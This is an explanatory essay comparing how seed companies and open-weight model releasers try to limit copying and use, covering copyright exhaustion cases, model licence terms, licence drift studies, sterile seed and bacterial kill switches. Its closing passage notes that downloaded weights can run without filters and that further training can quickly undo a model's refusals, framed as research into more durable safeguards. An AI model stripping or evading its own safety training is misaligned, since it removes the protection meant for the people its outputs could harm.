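Copyright has its own version of exhaustion, called the first sale doctrine in the US. The owner of a lawfully made copy may sell it, lend it or give it away. This works better for printed books than for files, because sending a file creates a new copy.

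ReDigi, a company founded in 2009, tried to build a second-hand market for songs bought on iTunes. Its software sent a song to its server in blocks of about 4,000 bytes, deleting each block from the seller's computer as it went, so the complete song never existed in two places. In *Capitol Records, LLC v. ReDigi Inc* (2018), the federal appeals court in New York still found infringement. Copyright protects recordings as fixed in physical objects, and storing the song on ReDigi's server fixed it in a new object, which reproduced it. The first-sale rule limits a copyright owner's control over distribution but not over reproduction. The court also rejected a fair use defence, mainly because the resales competed directly with the record companies' own sales, according to the US Copyright Office's *Capitol Records, LLC v. ReDigi Inc*. ReDigi had agreed to damages of $3.5 million, subject to its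 appeal.

*ReDigi and the Path Forward for Digital Exhaustion*, published on Perzanowski's website, criticises the court for giving no clear basis for treating copies on ReDigi's server as infringing while assuming that a music buyer could lawfully copy songs to a thumb drive. The objection is fair, but under the court's distinction someone can probably sell a drive that holds a lawfully acquired model without infringing copyright. First sale does not allow them to upload the model, even if they delete their own file afterwards.

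A software company can also prevent a first sale from taking place at all. Autodesk supplied its design program on discs under a licence that kept title with Autodesk, barred transfer without its consent and restricted use. An architecture firm paid $495 a copy to upgrade, instead of the $3,750 price of a new licence, on condition that it destroy the old discs. It sold them to Timothy Vernor, who offered them on eBay. In *Vernor v. Autodesk, Inc* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, treated a software user as a licensee rather than an owner if the copyright holder does three things:

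- It specifies that it is granting a licence.
- It significantly restricts the user's ability to transfer the software.
- It imposes notable restrictions on use.

Autodesk had done all three. Since the firm that sold Vernor the discs had never owned them, he did not own them either, and his sales infringed. His customers would also infringe by installing the program, because running a program copies it into memory, and only the owner of a copy can rely on the Copyright Act's exception for copies essential to running it.

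Giving copies away makes a licence harder to establish. In *UMG v. Augusto* (2011), the same court found that a record company had given up ownership of promotional CDs it had posted, unrequested, to reviewers and radio stations. A label forbidding resale did not make the recipients licensees. Downloading a model is more deliberate than receiving an unrequested CD, particularly if the user has to accept terms first, but a releaser that doesn't track copies or expect them back would have some difficulty arguing that it still owns them.

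The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view of downloaded software in *UsedSoft v Oracle* (2012). UsedSoft, a German company, resold licences for Oracle's programs, which its customers downloaded from Oracle's website. The court held that a company sells a copy when it supplies a download and grants, for a fee, the right to use it for an unlimited period. Calling the deal a licence therefore does not avoid exhaustion, as it can under *Vernor*. The ruling also treats later buyers as lawful acquirers who may make the copies they need, which *ReDigi* would not allow. A customer who resells a licence must stop using their own copy. *When is Copyright Exhausted by a Software Licence?* (Stothers, 2012) explains that they also cannot split a licence for several copies and resell the parts.

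This ruling is a poor fit for weights released for free. According to Inner Temple Library's case summary, *Usedsoft GmbH v Oracle International Corp* (2012), the download itself can be free, but the right to use the program must be granted for a fee that reflects the copy's economic value. The ruling also covers only computer programs. In *Tom Kabinet* (2019), the same court refused to extend exhaustion to downloaded e-books, so the result for weights could depend on whether they are more like programs or e-books.

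### One model and two downloads

Suppose an insurance company in Chicago downloads an open-weight model. The licence lets anyone copy, modify and share the model, provided that they pass on the licence, but forbids using the model in weapons. The company loads the model, fine-tunes it on old claims and uploads the result to a public site, where a stranger downloads it. Assume that US copyright protects the weights, which is doubtful.

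| Step | Does it make a copy? | Did the licence allow it? | Would exhaustion matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company downloads the model | Yes, on its drive | Yes | Not to the download, though it may let the company sell the drive |
| It loads the model | Yes, in memory | Yes | Possibly, because an owner may not need the licence |
| It fine-tunes the model | Yes, an altered one | Yes | No |
| It uploads the fine-tune | Yes, on the site's server | Yes, if it passes on the licence | No |
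| The stranger downloads the fine-tune | Yes, on the stranger's drive | Yes | Not to the download |

Every step makes a copy, and the licence permits all of them. Exhaustion could make a difference only to loading. Because this licence lets people transfer the model freely, the company would probably count as the owner of its copy under *Vernor*. It could then load the weights without relying on the licence, if weights are a computer program. To claim copyright at all, a releaser may well have to argue that they are, and its users could then rely on the same argument.

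The exception for owners does not cover every installation. *Vernor* describes an earlier case in which a sheriff's department bought 3,663 software licences and installed the program on 6,007 computers. The extra installations were not essential to using the program, so the exception would not have covered them even if the department had owned its copies. An insurer that put its model on fifty servers without a licence to do so might face the same objection.

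Fine-tuning more clearly requires permission. The copyright exception lets the owner of a copy adapt a program only where that is essential to running it, and the owner may not pass on the adapted version without the copyright holder's consent. Uploading the fine-tuned model also creates the kind of server copy that *ReDigi* held to be infringing, though *ReDigi* would probably not apply to an adapter uploaded on its own.

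Like Bowman at the grain elevator, the stranger got the product from an intermediary and made no agreement with the original developer. But Monsanto had never given anyone permission to plant the elevator's beans, while the stranger has permission because common open licences such as Apache 2.0 grant rights from the original author to each person who receives the work.

If the insurer had uploaded the model without the licence, it might have infringed, since the releaser allowed sharing only with the licence included. In patent law, a stranger who knew of the breach could then be liable under *General Talking Pictures*. That rule may matter more for weights than for ordinary goods, because a site that passes on a model has to copy it and so depends on the scope of its own licence, while a shop can resell a cartridge without making a new one.

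### Permission to copy and control over use

Under *Bowman*, each new generation of Monsanto's patented seed needed the company's consent, which it gave for one season at a time and could refuse to give again. A releaser whose licence lets anyone copy and share the weights has consented to new copies in advance. Apache 2.0 also makes its copyright permission perpetual and irrevocable. The releaser can still enforce any conditions it attached to copying, but it can no longer object to the copying itself.

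Even a full right to prevent copying would not cover much of what people do with a model, including some kinds of misuse. If someone lawfully downloads a model and runs it to write fraudulent emails, the emails contain none of the weights, and the only new copy is the temporary one in memory. US copyright includes no general right over the use of a work. Patent law does include such a right, but the right ends for each item that the patent holder sells or gives away.

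A releaser could write a licence strict enough to make users licensees under *Vernor*, then argue that anyone who loads the model into memory for a forbidden purpose copies it without permission. The Ninth Circuit largely rejected that argument in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). *World of Warcraft* players had broken the game's terms by using software that played for them. The court held that this breached their contract but did not infringe copyright, because the rule they broke did not concern copying or any of copyright's other exclusive rights. A court would probably treat a breach of a ban on writing fraudulent emails the same way.

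Patent law might give a releaser slightly more control. Nobody ships a finished article when a user downloads a model, so a releaser could describe the user as a licensed manufacturer who makes a single copy. A licence to make copies only for research would then resemble the licence to make amplifiers only for home radio, and downloading the model for a commercial product would infringe. But a court might just as easily treat the download as the delivery of an item, and exhaustion would then apply as it did to the free glucose meters. The argument is also weak against someone who downloads a model for research and later finds another use, because they made the copy within the licence.

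Seed companies had less need for a separate right over use, because growing a crop multiplies the seed. A company that controls copying can therefore charge for each year's use, whereas running a model leaves no lasting new copy to charge for.

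## Writing licence terms and checking whether they survive

Farmers need permission to grow patented seed, and Monsanto gave it in a contract that also limited what they could do with the harvest. Developers who release model weights put similar terms in the licence that comes with the model. But farmers had to sign the contract before planting, whereas many people can copy a model and pass it on without any of them agreeing to terms.

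### Monsanto's agreement

Whoever ran the farm had to sign Monsanto's three-page agreement for the 2011 season (Monsanto, 2011). It took effect only when the company's head office in St. Louis issued a licence number, which seed dealers could not do. Monsanto therefore had a list of everyone it had licensed to plant its seed. Monsanto (2014) told growers that the agreement did not routinely expire. People who planted only conventional seed did not need to sign it.

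The grower could plant the seed for one commercial crop and sell the harvest, subject to several restrictions:

- The grower could not save any of the harvest for planting, or supply it to anyone else for planting.
- The grower could not give unused seed to another person to plant.
- Breeding and research were forbidden, apart from comparing yields and growing methods for the grower's own use.
- The grower had to hand over relevant farm records within seven days of a written request. With seven days' written notice, Monsanto could also enter the fields and take samples from crops, bins and wagons.

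Growers who sold or leased out a planted field also had to tell the new occupier in writing that the occupier needed their own agreement.

If a grower broke the terms, the licence ended automatically but the grower's duties continued. Signing a new form was not enough to get another licence, because Monsanto first had to acknowledge the earlier breach in writing. A grower who lost in court also had to pay Monsanto's legal and investigation costs. For a farmer who wanted the new varieties the following spring, losing the licence could matter as much as the damages.

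Monsanto's agreement licensed a list of patents, which protected the company even against people who had never signed. The agreement also gave Monsanto rights that a patent does not, such as inspecting farms and having most disputes heard in St. Louis.

*Seeds for Rent* (2025), by Spiegel, Wickham and Zamurs, compares the current seed contracts of Bayer (which bought Monsanto in 2018), Corteva and Syngenta, and finds that their terms barely differ. Corteva can enter a farm on three days' notice during the agreement and for a year afterwards. All three companies also print terms on the seed bag, and these apply even to farmers who have not signed the full agreement. Some terms are stricter than the law. For example, the contracts forbid research with a protected variety, which the US statute on plant varieties allows. Farmers cannot easily refuse these terms because four companies control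 80% of US corn seed sales and 75% of soybean seed sales, according to Spiegel and colleagues.

### What model licences require

Someone choosing a model has many more options, including models with hardly any conditions. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. About 61% had a permissive licence, which lets people do almost anything if they keep certain notices. Only 21% came with a policy listing forbidden uses, and 15% had no explicit licence.

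The table compares seven licences. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard software licences. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, published OpenMDW specifically for models. RAIL (Responsible AI License) is a family of licences that includes the one for the first public version of Stable Diffusion. Moonshot, a Chinese company, added one clause to the MIT licence for its Kimi K2 model.

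| Licence | What counts as a derivative, and whether distilled copies do | What a person must pass on | Use restrictions | Naming and size thresholds | Termination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta, 2025) | "Derivative works", with no definition; distilled copies have a naming duty | A copy of the licence | Yes, in a separate policy | "Built with Llama" on products; "Llama" must begin the name of any published model trained with Llama or its outputs; companies with over 700 million monthly users need a separate licence | Meta may end it for any breach, and the user must delete the model |
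| Gemma terms (Google, through Gemma 3) | Modified versions and models trained to perform similarly, including distilled copies | A copy of the terms, and the use restrictions as an enforceable part of any later agreement | Yes, in a separate policy | None | Google may end it for any breach, and the user must delete the model and derivatives |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (2022) | Nearly the same as Gemma, including distilled copies | A copy of the licence, and the use restrictions as an enforceable part of any later agreement | Yes, listed in the licence | None | Only the patent permission ends, if the user sues over patents |
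| Kimi K2 (Moonshot, 2025) | No definition; silent on distilled copies | The copyright and licence notices | None | Commercial products with over 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display "Kimi K2" | No clause |
| MIT, as used for DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | No definition; DeepSeek expressly allows distillation | The copyright and licence notices | None | None | No clause |
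| OpenMDW 1.0 (2025) | No definition; places no limits on outputs | A copy of the licence and any notices of origin | None | None | Ends for anyone who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, except in response to a suit |
| Apache 2.0 (2004) | Works based on the original that add original authorship; distilled copies probably don't count | A copy of the licence, existing notices and a note of changed files | None | None | Only the patent permission ends, if the user sues over patents |

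Google and the RAIL drafters define derivatives to include distilled copies, meaning models trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly. Parties can agree to this definition, but it does not extend copyright to distilled copies made by someone who never agreed. Meta once banned the use of Llama's outputs to improve other companies' models, but replaced the ban with the naming rule in July 2024.

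The licences also differ in what they require when someone passes the model on. Meta only requires people who republish Llama to include a copy of the licence. Google and the RAIL drafters use a true flow-down term, under which a modifier must make the use restrictions binding on the next user. That creates a contract between the modifier and the user, so the modifier would normally be the one with a claim if the user breaks it. Google could sue on that contract only if a court treated Google as an intended beneficiary. The Google and RAIL licences also reserve a right to restrict use remotely, but this doesn't work once the weights are on someone else's machine.

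Meta requires a company to negotiate a new licence only if it had more than 700 million users when the model was released, so a start-up that grows past that number later can keep using the model under the existing licence. Moonshot's threshold applies whenever a product reaches it, but the product's owner then has to display the model's name rather than negotiate a new licence.

Some developers have dropped restrictions from their licences. DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under a licence that listed forbidden uses, and released R1 a month later under the MIT licence. Google moved to Apache 2.0 with Gemma 4 in April 2026. Meta has kept at least some conditions, as the title of Chen's *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (2026) indicates. The Llama licence still applies to the Llama models and their derivatives.

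A releaser cannot easily combine a permissive licence with a list of forbidden uses. Alibaba publishes most Qwen models under Apache 2.0 and has a separate usage policy that neither the licences nor the model pages mention. Chae and colleagues argue that Apache 2.0 leaves no room for such a policy because it grants broad rights and sets out all the conditions on redistribution. Someone who modifies a model can add restrictions to their own version, but anyone who dislikes those restrictions can use the original instead.

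A model derived from several others can inherit several sets of terms. DeepSeek published its small distilled models under the MIT licence, but Chae and colleagues note that the terms of the models these were built from apply too. A person who downloads one of the Llama-based versions therefore also has to comply with Meta's licence.

### Why a condition can bind a stranger

A copyright owner can make a licence term either a condition or a promise. If the owner writes "you may copy this if you keep my name on it", keeping the name is a condition, so someone who copies the work without the name has no permission and infringes copyright. If the owner writes "you may copy this, and you promise to keep my name on it", the person has permission either way, and removing the name is only a breach of contract.

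The leading US case on this distinction, *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), concerned free software for controlling model trains. Robert Jacobsen managed the group of volunteers who wrote it. Anyone could copy and change the files "provided that" they credited the source and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files into a commercial product and did neither. The trial judge thought this could at most be a breach of contract. A federal appeals court held that the words "provided that" created conditions, so Katzer's copying could infringe copyright. The court added that missing credit can harm authors who charge nothing, because credit brings a free project users and contributors.

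A licence condition can bind strangers because copyright applies to everybody. Suppose someone modifies a model, removes its licence and uploads it, and a stranger downloads it. The stranger has promised nothing, but if copyright protects the weights, they need permission to copy them, and the releaser has offered permission only on its conditions. Not knowing the conditions is no defence to infringement, though it may reduce the damages. If the releaser had instead given everyone permission to copy and asked for a promise in return, the stranger would be free to copy.

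The wording therefore matters. MIT, Apache 2.0, the Gemma terms and the RAIL licence all permit republishing only on stated conditions. Meta's licence grants the rights first and then lists what the user "shall" do, which looks more like a set of promises. A court could still read them as conditions. Meta can also end the licence after a breach, which would make any further copying an infringement.

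For models, this method depends on copyright in the weights, which is doubtful. Henderson and Lemley conclude that the threat behind open-source licences probably won't work for most AI companies. They also consider relying instead on copyright in the software that comes with a model. That software is probably protected, but users can run the weights with other programs.

The other weakness would remain even if courts protected weights. Under *MDY v. Blizzard*, a duty to keep a notice when republishing a model could be a condition of the licence, because it concerns copying, but the releaser would probably have to enforce a ban on fraud as a promise.

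### Who has agreed to the contract

A contract binds the people who made it, a rule that lawyers call privity. Henderson and Lemley describe how US courts decide whether an internet user has agreed to terms. Courts enforce terms that the user had to click to accept, but generally not terms that sit behind a link on a page. Terms announced in a notice beside a sign-in button fall between the two.

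People who download Llama or Stable Diffusion from the official pages have to click to accept the licence, so Meta has a contract with its direct downloaders. But others regularly re-upload the models with the terms changed or missing. Henderson and Lemley found a website that let visitors use Stable Diffusion without showing them any terms. Meta's licence is worded to cover anyone who uses any part of the model, but a court is unlikely to hold someone to terms they had no reason to know about.

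Seed companies attach terms to each bag, and courts have sometimes enforced similar terms, attached to a particular object or copy of a program, against later owners. They are reluctant to do so when the company owns no right in what it is restricting. A seed bag reaches the farmer with its tag on, and the company can still rely on its patent if the tag is gone, but a licence file stays with a model only if every uploader leaves it in place.

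The releaser could still sue whoever first passed the model on without the terms. But the defendant may be a student or a small company with little money, and winning the case would not bind anyone who already has the model.

### When copyright law overrides a contract

Even a person who clicked "I accept" may have a defence, because US federal copyright law preempts (overrides) state-law claims, including some contract claims, that protect rights equivalent to copyright. Courts usually ask whether the claim requires proof of an extra element that makes it different in kind from copyright infringement, but they disagree about whether a contract supplies that element.

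*ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) is the best precedent for releasers. ProCD compiled listings from more than 3,000 telephone directories onto discs and sold them cheaply to consumers under a licence that banned commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy and resold the listings online. The appeals court in Chicago assumed that copyright did not protect the listings but enforced the licence anyway. Judge Frank Easterbrook reasoned that copyright restricts everyone, whereas a contract affects only the people who agree to it. He added that someone who found the disc in the street would not be bound by the licence. Many other courts follow this ruling.

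The appeals court in New York reached the opposite conclusion in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius runs a website where music fans write out song lyrics, and its terms forbid copying them. It accused Google of displaying its transcriptions, obtained through another company, in search results. Genius did not own the songs, so it sued for breach of contract. The court held that copyright law overrode the claim because Genius was trying to control reproduction, which copyright already covers. The ruling is not a binding precedent, but the Supreme Court declined to hear Genius's appeal in 2023.

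A releaser with no copyright in its weights is in much the same position as Genius. Its contract can still be preempted, because courts often apply the preemption rule to facts, ideas and other material that copyright does not protect. Otherwise a company could use a contract to regain the control that Congress had refused it. One appeals court held in 2004 that ideas fall outside copyright's subject matter altogether, so state law can protect them. A releaser could try the same argument for weights, but Henderson and Lemley hope that other courts will ignore the decision.

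*X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) went further than *Genius*. Bright Data collected public posts from the social network X and sold them, which X's terms forbade. The users owned the posts, and X had only a licence to display them. Judge William Alsup, a federal trial judge in California, asked whether enforcing the terms would obstruct the purposes of copyright law. He gave three reasons for thinking it would:

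- X was trying to exclude others from posts it had no exclusive right to.
- Its terms would have prevented copying that the law permits as fair use.
- They would also have fenced off material that Congress left free for everyone, such as user names and counts of likes.

Alsup distinguished X's terms from a negotiated deal between two companies. X had imposed the same terms on hundreds of millions of people, which made them work much like a private copyright law. The contract in *ProCD* survived because it did not bind strangers, but a model's releaser needs terms that do. This is a problem for anyone drafting a model licence, because the closer the licence comes to binding everyone who uses the model, the more it resembles the copyright that the releaser lacks.

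The outcome may depend on where the releaser sues. Meta and Google both chose California law for the licences in the table. California is in the Ninth Circuit, whose position Henderson and Lemley consider uncertain.

### Use restrictions and bans on competing

Henderson and Lemley think a ban on harmful uses is more likely to survive preemption than a ban on building a competing product. A term against impersonating real people protects privacy and reputation, and one against writing malicious code protects public safety. Copyright gives authors no such rights, so a court can more easily find the extra element needed to avoid preemption.

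They compare the releaser's position to that of the surfers in *Downing v. Abercrombie & Fitch* (2001), who sued a clothing company that had printed a photograph of them. The Ninth Circuit let their claim go ahead because, besides republishing the photograph, the company had named the surfers and used them to sell shirts like the ones they were wearing. A releaser could similarly argue that it objects to the harm a user does with the model rather than to the copying.

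A ban on competing is more like copyright, because it stops people from copying and building on material that the releaser may not own. Even a company with a valid copyright can lose the ability to enforce it if its licence restricts too much. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), an appeals court refused to enforce the copyright in a program whose licence forbade customers to develop competing software for 99 years. Judges may also have little sympathy for AI companies that trained on other people's work, called it fair use and then tried to forbid others to learn from their models.

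Some terms are harder to classify. A licence that allows only non-commercial use works partly like a demand for payment, and most courts let companies enforce promises to pay. Meta's 700-million-user threshold could be defended in the same way because it requires large companies to negotiate with Meta, but it also lets Meta refuse its biggest rivals a licence at any price.

A court may refuse to enforce a term even if the company presents it as a rule for responsible use. Midjourney, which runs an image generator, once warned users that it would collect money from them if they infringed someone else's intellectual property and this cost the company money. Henderson and Lemley think courts would probably treat that as a copyright claim in the form of a contract term. They also admit that courts could use Alsup's reasoning to reject genuine safety terms, though they expect judges to be reluctant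 to side with people who used a model to deceive or harm others.

Even a releaser that won in court might gain little. Contract damages compensate for the releaser's own loss, and a fraudster who uses a free model mostly harms other people. A court order to stop the fraud would be more useful, but the releaser would first have to identify the fraudster and show that they had agreed to the licence.

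### Terms that work without a lawsuit

Despite these doubts, many companies comply with licences without waiting for a court to test them. *Unlocking the Weights*, the law firm Cooley's advice to businesses, treats the licence as the first legal question about any open-weight model. It tells companies to look for limits on commercial use, user numbers, branding and the training of competing models, and to investigate the origins of any model that has been modified or obtained through an intermediary. It does not suggest that companies ignore terms that may be unenforceable.

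This is evidence of what lawyers recommend, and clients don't always follow that advice. Still, a large company has good reasons to be careful, since it is easy to find, has money to pay damages, and may want a good relationship with the releaser. For most companies, picking an Apache-licensed model is cheaper than litigating over Meta's terms. The size thresholds in the Llama and Kimi licences apply only to large companies, so they may work better than terms addressed to everyone.

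Hosting sites and cloud services, which store models or run them for users, can also apply licence terms on a releaser's behalf. Chen reports that Meta offers Muse Spark Open through Hugging Face, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Each could ask users to accept a licence before downloading the model. Chae and colleagues propose that hosts do this and remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. They argue that a published list of forbidden uses can set expectations among developers even where no one can enforce it.

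Neither kind of pressure has much effect on a private user. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) promotes the model for use on a desktop computer. Once the model is on that computer, the host cannot see what the user does with it.

### How often the terms survive

Several studies have measured licence drift, the change or loss of terms as people modify models, republish them or build them into software. Drift weakens promises more than conditions. A condition backed by copyright still applies after a modifier replaces the licence with MIT, but a promise usually binds the next user only if they see and accept the terms. If the original terms are missing, the releaser may have no contract with that user and so lose the most plausible way to enforce a ban on harmful uses.

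In the closest study of derivatives, Laufer and colleagues built a family tree of models and compared each model's licence with that of the model it came from. The licences differed in 14.98% of 320,065 pairs, or about 48,000 cases. The researchers ranked the 20 most common licences, with Gemma and several Llama licences near the top and various open licences at the bottom, and found that 84% of the changes went down the ranking. Derivatives that dropped the Gemma licence most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which includes Google's use restrictions.

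The 15% includes lawful changes, such as a modifier adding restrictions to an MIT model, so it is not a rate of violations. A modifier who left the label unchanged may still have broken the licence's other terms. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of being sued. Carelessness may also be part of the explanation. A derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have descriptions that refer to automatic generation.

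The most widely quoted figure, 35.5%, is about software that uses models. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), by Jewitt, Li and colleagues, began with the records of 1.6 million Hugging Face models. The researchers searched Python code on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, for the names of the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes. After checking that the code loaded a model, they had about 136,000 projects using 6,999 models. They used a program to identify the licences in each project and compared these with the model's licence.

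Of 362,424 pairings of a model with a project, 128,568 broke the researchers' compatibility rules. In 85% of those, a project with only a permissive licence used a model with a machine-learning licence such as Llama's or RAIL. Only 0.4% of projects kept the machine-learning licence of the model they used. Violations were far less common across all pairings, at about 35%, because these include models that had permissive licences to begin with.

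The result depends heavily on which compatibility rules are used. Under an older set, 1.1% of the same pairings conflict, and under one used by the European Commission, 3.2% do. Jewitt and colleagues prefer their own rules because the others miss the special terms in machine-learning licences, which often require an application to include the original licence.

That is a fair reason, but the 35.5% figure probably overstates the number of breaches. An application may contain only a line of code that downloads the model from its original Hugging Face page when a user runs the application. The developer can put an MIT licence on that code without relicensing the model. The figure is better evidence that people who find the application would not learn about the model's restrictions from it.

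The permissive licences MIT and Apache 2.0 require people who pass on a work to include the licence text, which is difficult if the original upload has only a label. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur et al., 2026), a second study by largely the same team, looked for the text in 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, another permissive licence. It was missing from 95.8% of them. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the software projects checked. Even when a model had both, only 5.75% of the applications using it kept its notice.

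Jewitt and colleagues warn that without the licence text, people who rely on the licence label might not have a valid licence. A court would probably be more lenient when the releaser chose the label itself, since a releaser that has advertised a model as MIT-licensed can hardly object when people treat it that way. The finding is more worrying for credit, because applications rarely honour even a request to keep the releaser's name on the model, which is about the smallest request a licence can contain.

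The most recent study, *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), again by Jewitt, Li and colleagues, traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model to an application. It sorted licences into broad categories and checked whether each category survived the next step. Machine-learning licences survived the step from model to application in 4.2% of cases. Permissive licences survived from dataset to application in 95.1% of cases, though an application could count as a match simply because its author preferred a permissive licence.

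The newer study covers only models whose makers declared their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face, and it calculated the 4.2% only from chains in which the dataset, model and application all had a recognised licence. The figure therefore doesn't show that compliance has improved tenfold since the 0.4% reported in 2025. It is also unrelated to the 4.2% of models that included their licence text in the earlier study. Like that study, the newer one has difficulty with applications that only fetch a model.

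StarCoder, a model that writes computer code, has a RAIL-type licence that forbids a list of harmful uses. Jewitt and colleagues found 321 applications that used StarCoder and had a recognised licence of their own, and 314 of them had dropped the StarCoder licence.

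## Building limits into the seed or the model

A limit built into a model's weights is copied along with them, whereas someone who republishes the model can leave out its licence. The limit also affects people who never agreed to any terms. Seed breeders have relied on one kind of built-in limit since the 1930s, and in recent years AI researchers have tried to build something similar into models.

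### Hybrid seed

A breeder of hybrid maize pollinates two groups of plants, each with its own pollen, for several generations, until the plants within each group are almost identical. The breeder then crosses the two inbred lines. The crossed seed grows into uniform plants that yield far more than either parent, an effect called hybrid vigour.

Both advantages fade when a farmer replants the harvest. Every plant in the hybrid crop has two different versions of each gene on which the parent lines differed. Its offspring get a random version from each side, so only half of them have two different versions of any such gene. The replanted field is uneven and has about half the hybrid vigour. The geneticist Sewall Wright expressed the loss in a formula in 1922:

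F₂ = F₁ − (F₁ − P)/n

Here F₁ is the hybrid's yield, P is the average yield of its inbred parents, n is the number of parents and F₂ is the yield from replanted seed. If a hybrid yields 10 tonnes a hectare and its two parents average 4, the replanted seed should yield 10 − 6/2 = 7 tonnes. Losing 30% of the crop usually costs a commercial grower more than buying new seed.

The limit is economic, so a farmer can still replant hybrids and accept the lower yield. Most of the loss comes with the first replanting. Some small farmers in Africa and Latin America replant hybrids because they can't afford new seed every year. Hybrids also do little to protect an added trait. If one parent line has two copies of a herbicide-tolerance gene and the other has none, three quarters of the seeds saved from the hybrid crop will still be tolerant.

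Seed companies wanted another way to stop replanting partly because crossing self-pollinating plants such as soybeans and wheat is difficult and expensive on a commercial scale. Even in crops where hybrids work well, the limit on replanting may not last. In 2022 an international team reported hybrid rice that cloned itself through its seed more than 95% of the time. Farmers could replant a reliable variety of this kind without losing the hybrid's vigour.

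### The sterile-seed patent

Genetic use restriction technology would have extended the limit to any seed crop. Delta and Pine Land, an American cotton seed company, developed it with the US Department of Agriculture, and the two received a patent on 3 March 1998, *Control of plant gene expression* by Keim, Oliver and colleagues (1998). One version makes a plant's seed sterile, using three added genes:

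1. A toxin gene can kill the plant's embryos. Its promoter, the stretch of DNA that turns a gene on, works only late in seed development. A spacer between the promoter and the gene keeps the toxin off.
2. A second gene makes an enzyme that cuts out the spacer.
3. A third gene makes a repressor, a protein that keeps the enzyme's gene off. While the repressor works, the plants are fertile, so the company can multiply its own seed.
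4. Just before selling the seed, the company soaks it in the antibiotic tetracycline. This disables the repressor, the seed makes the enzyme, and the enzyme removes the spacer permanently.
5. The farmer sows the seed and the crop grows normally, because the toxin's promoter is not yet active.
6. When the new seeds are nearly mature, the promoter turns on the toxin gene and the embryos die. The farmer can sell the harvest for oil, food or fibre, but it will not sprout.

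A related version leaves the seed fertile but turns off a valuable trait, such as insect resistance, unless the farmer buys a chemical to activate it.

The sterile version depends on every part working in nearly every seed. If the tetracycline failed to reach some of the seeds, the spacer would stay in place and those seeds would produce fertile offspring. Nobody knows how often this would happen on farms, because no company has sold this kind of seed.

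USDA called the invention a "Technology Protection System" and presented it as a way to encourage crop improvement. The argument was strongest for crops such as wheat and cotton, whose seed farmers could easily save, so companies had less reason to invest in new varieties. Sterility might also stop engineered genes from spreading to wild plants.

Opponents called it "Terminator". An early attack, ETC Group's *US Patent on New Genetic Technology Will Prevent Farmers from Saving Seed* (1998), pointed out that the patent covered all plant species, and conventionally bred seed as well as engineered crops. Poor farmers who replant their harvest had the most to lose, particularly if they bought grain without knowing it was sterile. Pollen was also a worry, because a crop with an active toxin gene could fertilise plants in a neighbour's field and kill some of the seed the neighbour meant to save,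 although the dead seeds could not spread the gene further.

Sterility would also have overridden the limits that legislators put on seed companies' rights. A patent expires after about 20 years, and European law lets farmers replant certain crops, but farmers could not have grown a crop from sterile seed in either case.

Monsanto was trying to buy Delta and Pine Land at the time and took much of the criticism. In October 1999 its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, promised in an open letter to the Rockefeller Foundation that Monsanto would not commercialise sterile-seed technology, but he did not rule out methods that switched off only a trait, not the seed's fertility. Monsanto dropped the purchase that December but bought the company in 2007.

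In May 2000 the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, recommended that governments not approve field tests of such seeds until there was adequate scientific data from strictly controlled experiments. They also recommended against commercial use until further studies had covered the ecological and social effects. They reaffirmed the decision in 2006. It is not binding, though people often call it a moratorium, and the United States has never joined the treaty. Brazil and India have also restricted the technology by law.

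### Microbes that should not survive outside the laboratory

Engineered bacteria are harder to contain than crops because they can divide every half hour and mutate as they do. Engineers usually contain them by making them depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, or by adding a kill switch, a genetic circuit that destroys the cell when a signal is missing or the surroundings change.

The usual benchmark is a US National Institutes of Health guideline that no more than one cell in 100 million should escape. A litre of dense bacterial culture can hold about a trillion cells, so a design that just meets the guideline could release 10,000 survivors.

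Two groups far exceeded the guideline in 2015. George Church's laboratory at Harvard redesigned essential proteins in the bacterium *E. coli* so that they needed a synthetic amino acid to work. The researchers found no escapees in their best strains, using a test that could detect about two in a trillion cells. Farren Isaacs's laboratory at Yale also made *E. coli* dependent on synthetic amino acids and found no escapees among about 100 billion cells.

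The kill switches that James Collins's group at MIT described in 2016 were less secure. One of them, the "Deadman" switch, kills the cell if a chemical is withdrawn. After several hours, its best version left about one cell in 10 million alive, or possibly fewer, which does not show that the switch meets the guideline.

Kill switches tend to do worse because a cell can escape through a mutation that simply breaks part of the switch. If one cell in a million has a broken toxin gene, that cell survives when the switch kills the others, and its descendants inherit the broken gene. Two independent toxins would both fail in about one cell in a trillion, since the probabilities multiply. But a single mutation in a shared control circuit could disable both. The switch can also slow a cell's growth, and mutants without it may then take over before anyone triggers it.

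A microbe is less likely to escape containment if several of its essential proteins need a synthetic amino acid. The cell would die if any of those proteins stopped working, so mutations would have to make each of them work without the amino acid. Dependence on a natural nutrient is a weaker limit, because the microbe may find the nutrient in soil or acquire genes from other bacteria that let it make its own.

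### Training models to withstand further training

For a released model, the limit has to be in the weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters that block dangerous requests, but people who download the weights can run them without the filters. Developers can also build in features that hinder distillation or identify copies, although these do not limit what a copied model can do.

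Most developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. A model that refuses may still have the knowledge to answer, and further training can quickly undo the refusals. Researchers therefore try to make refusals more durable, or to ensure that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

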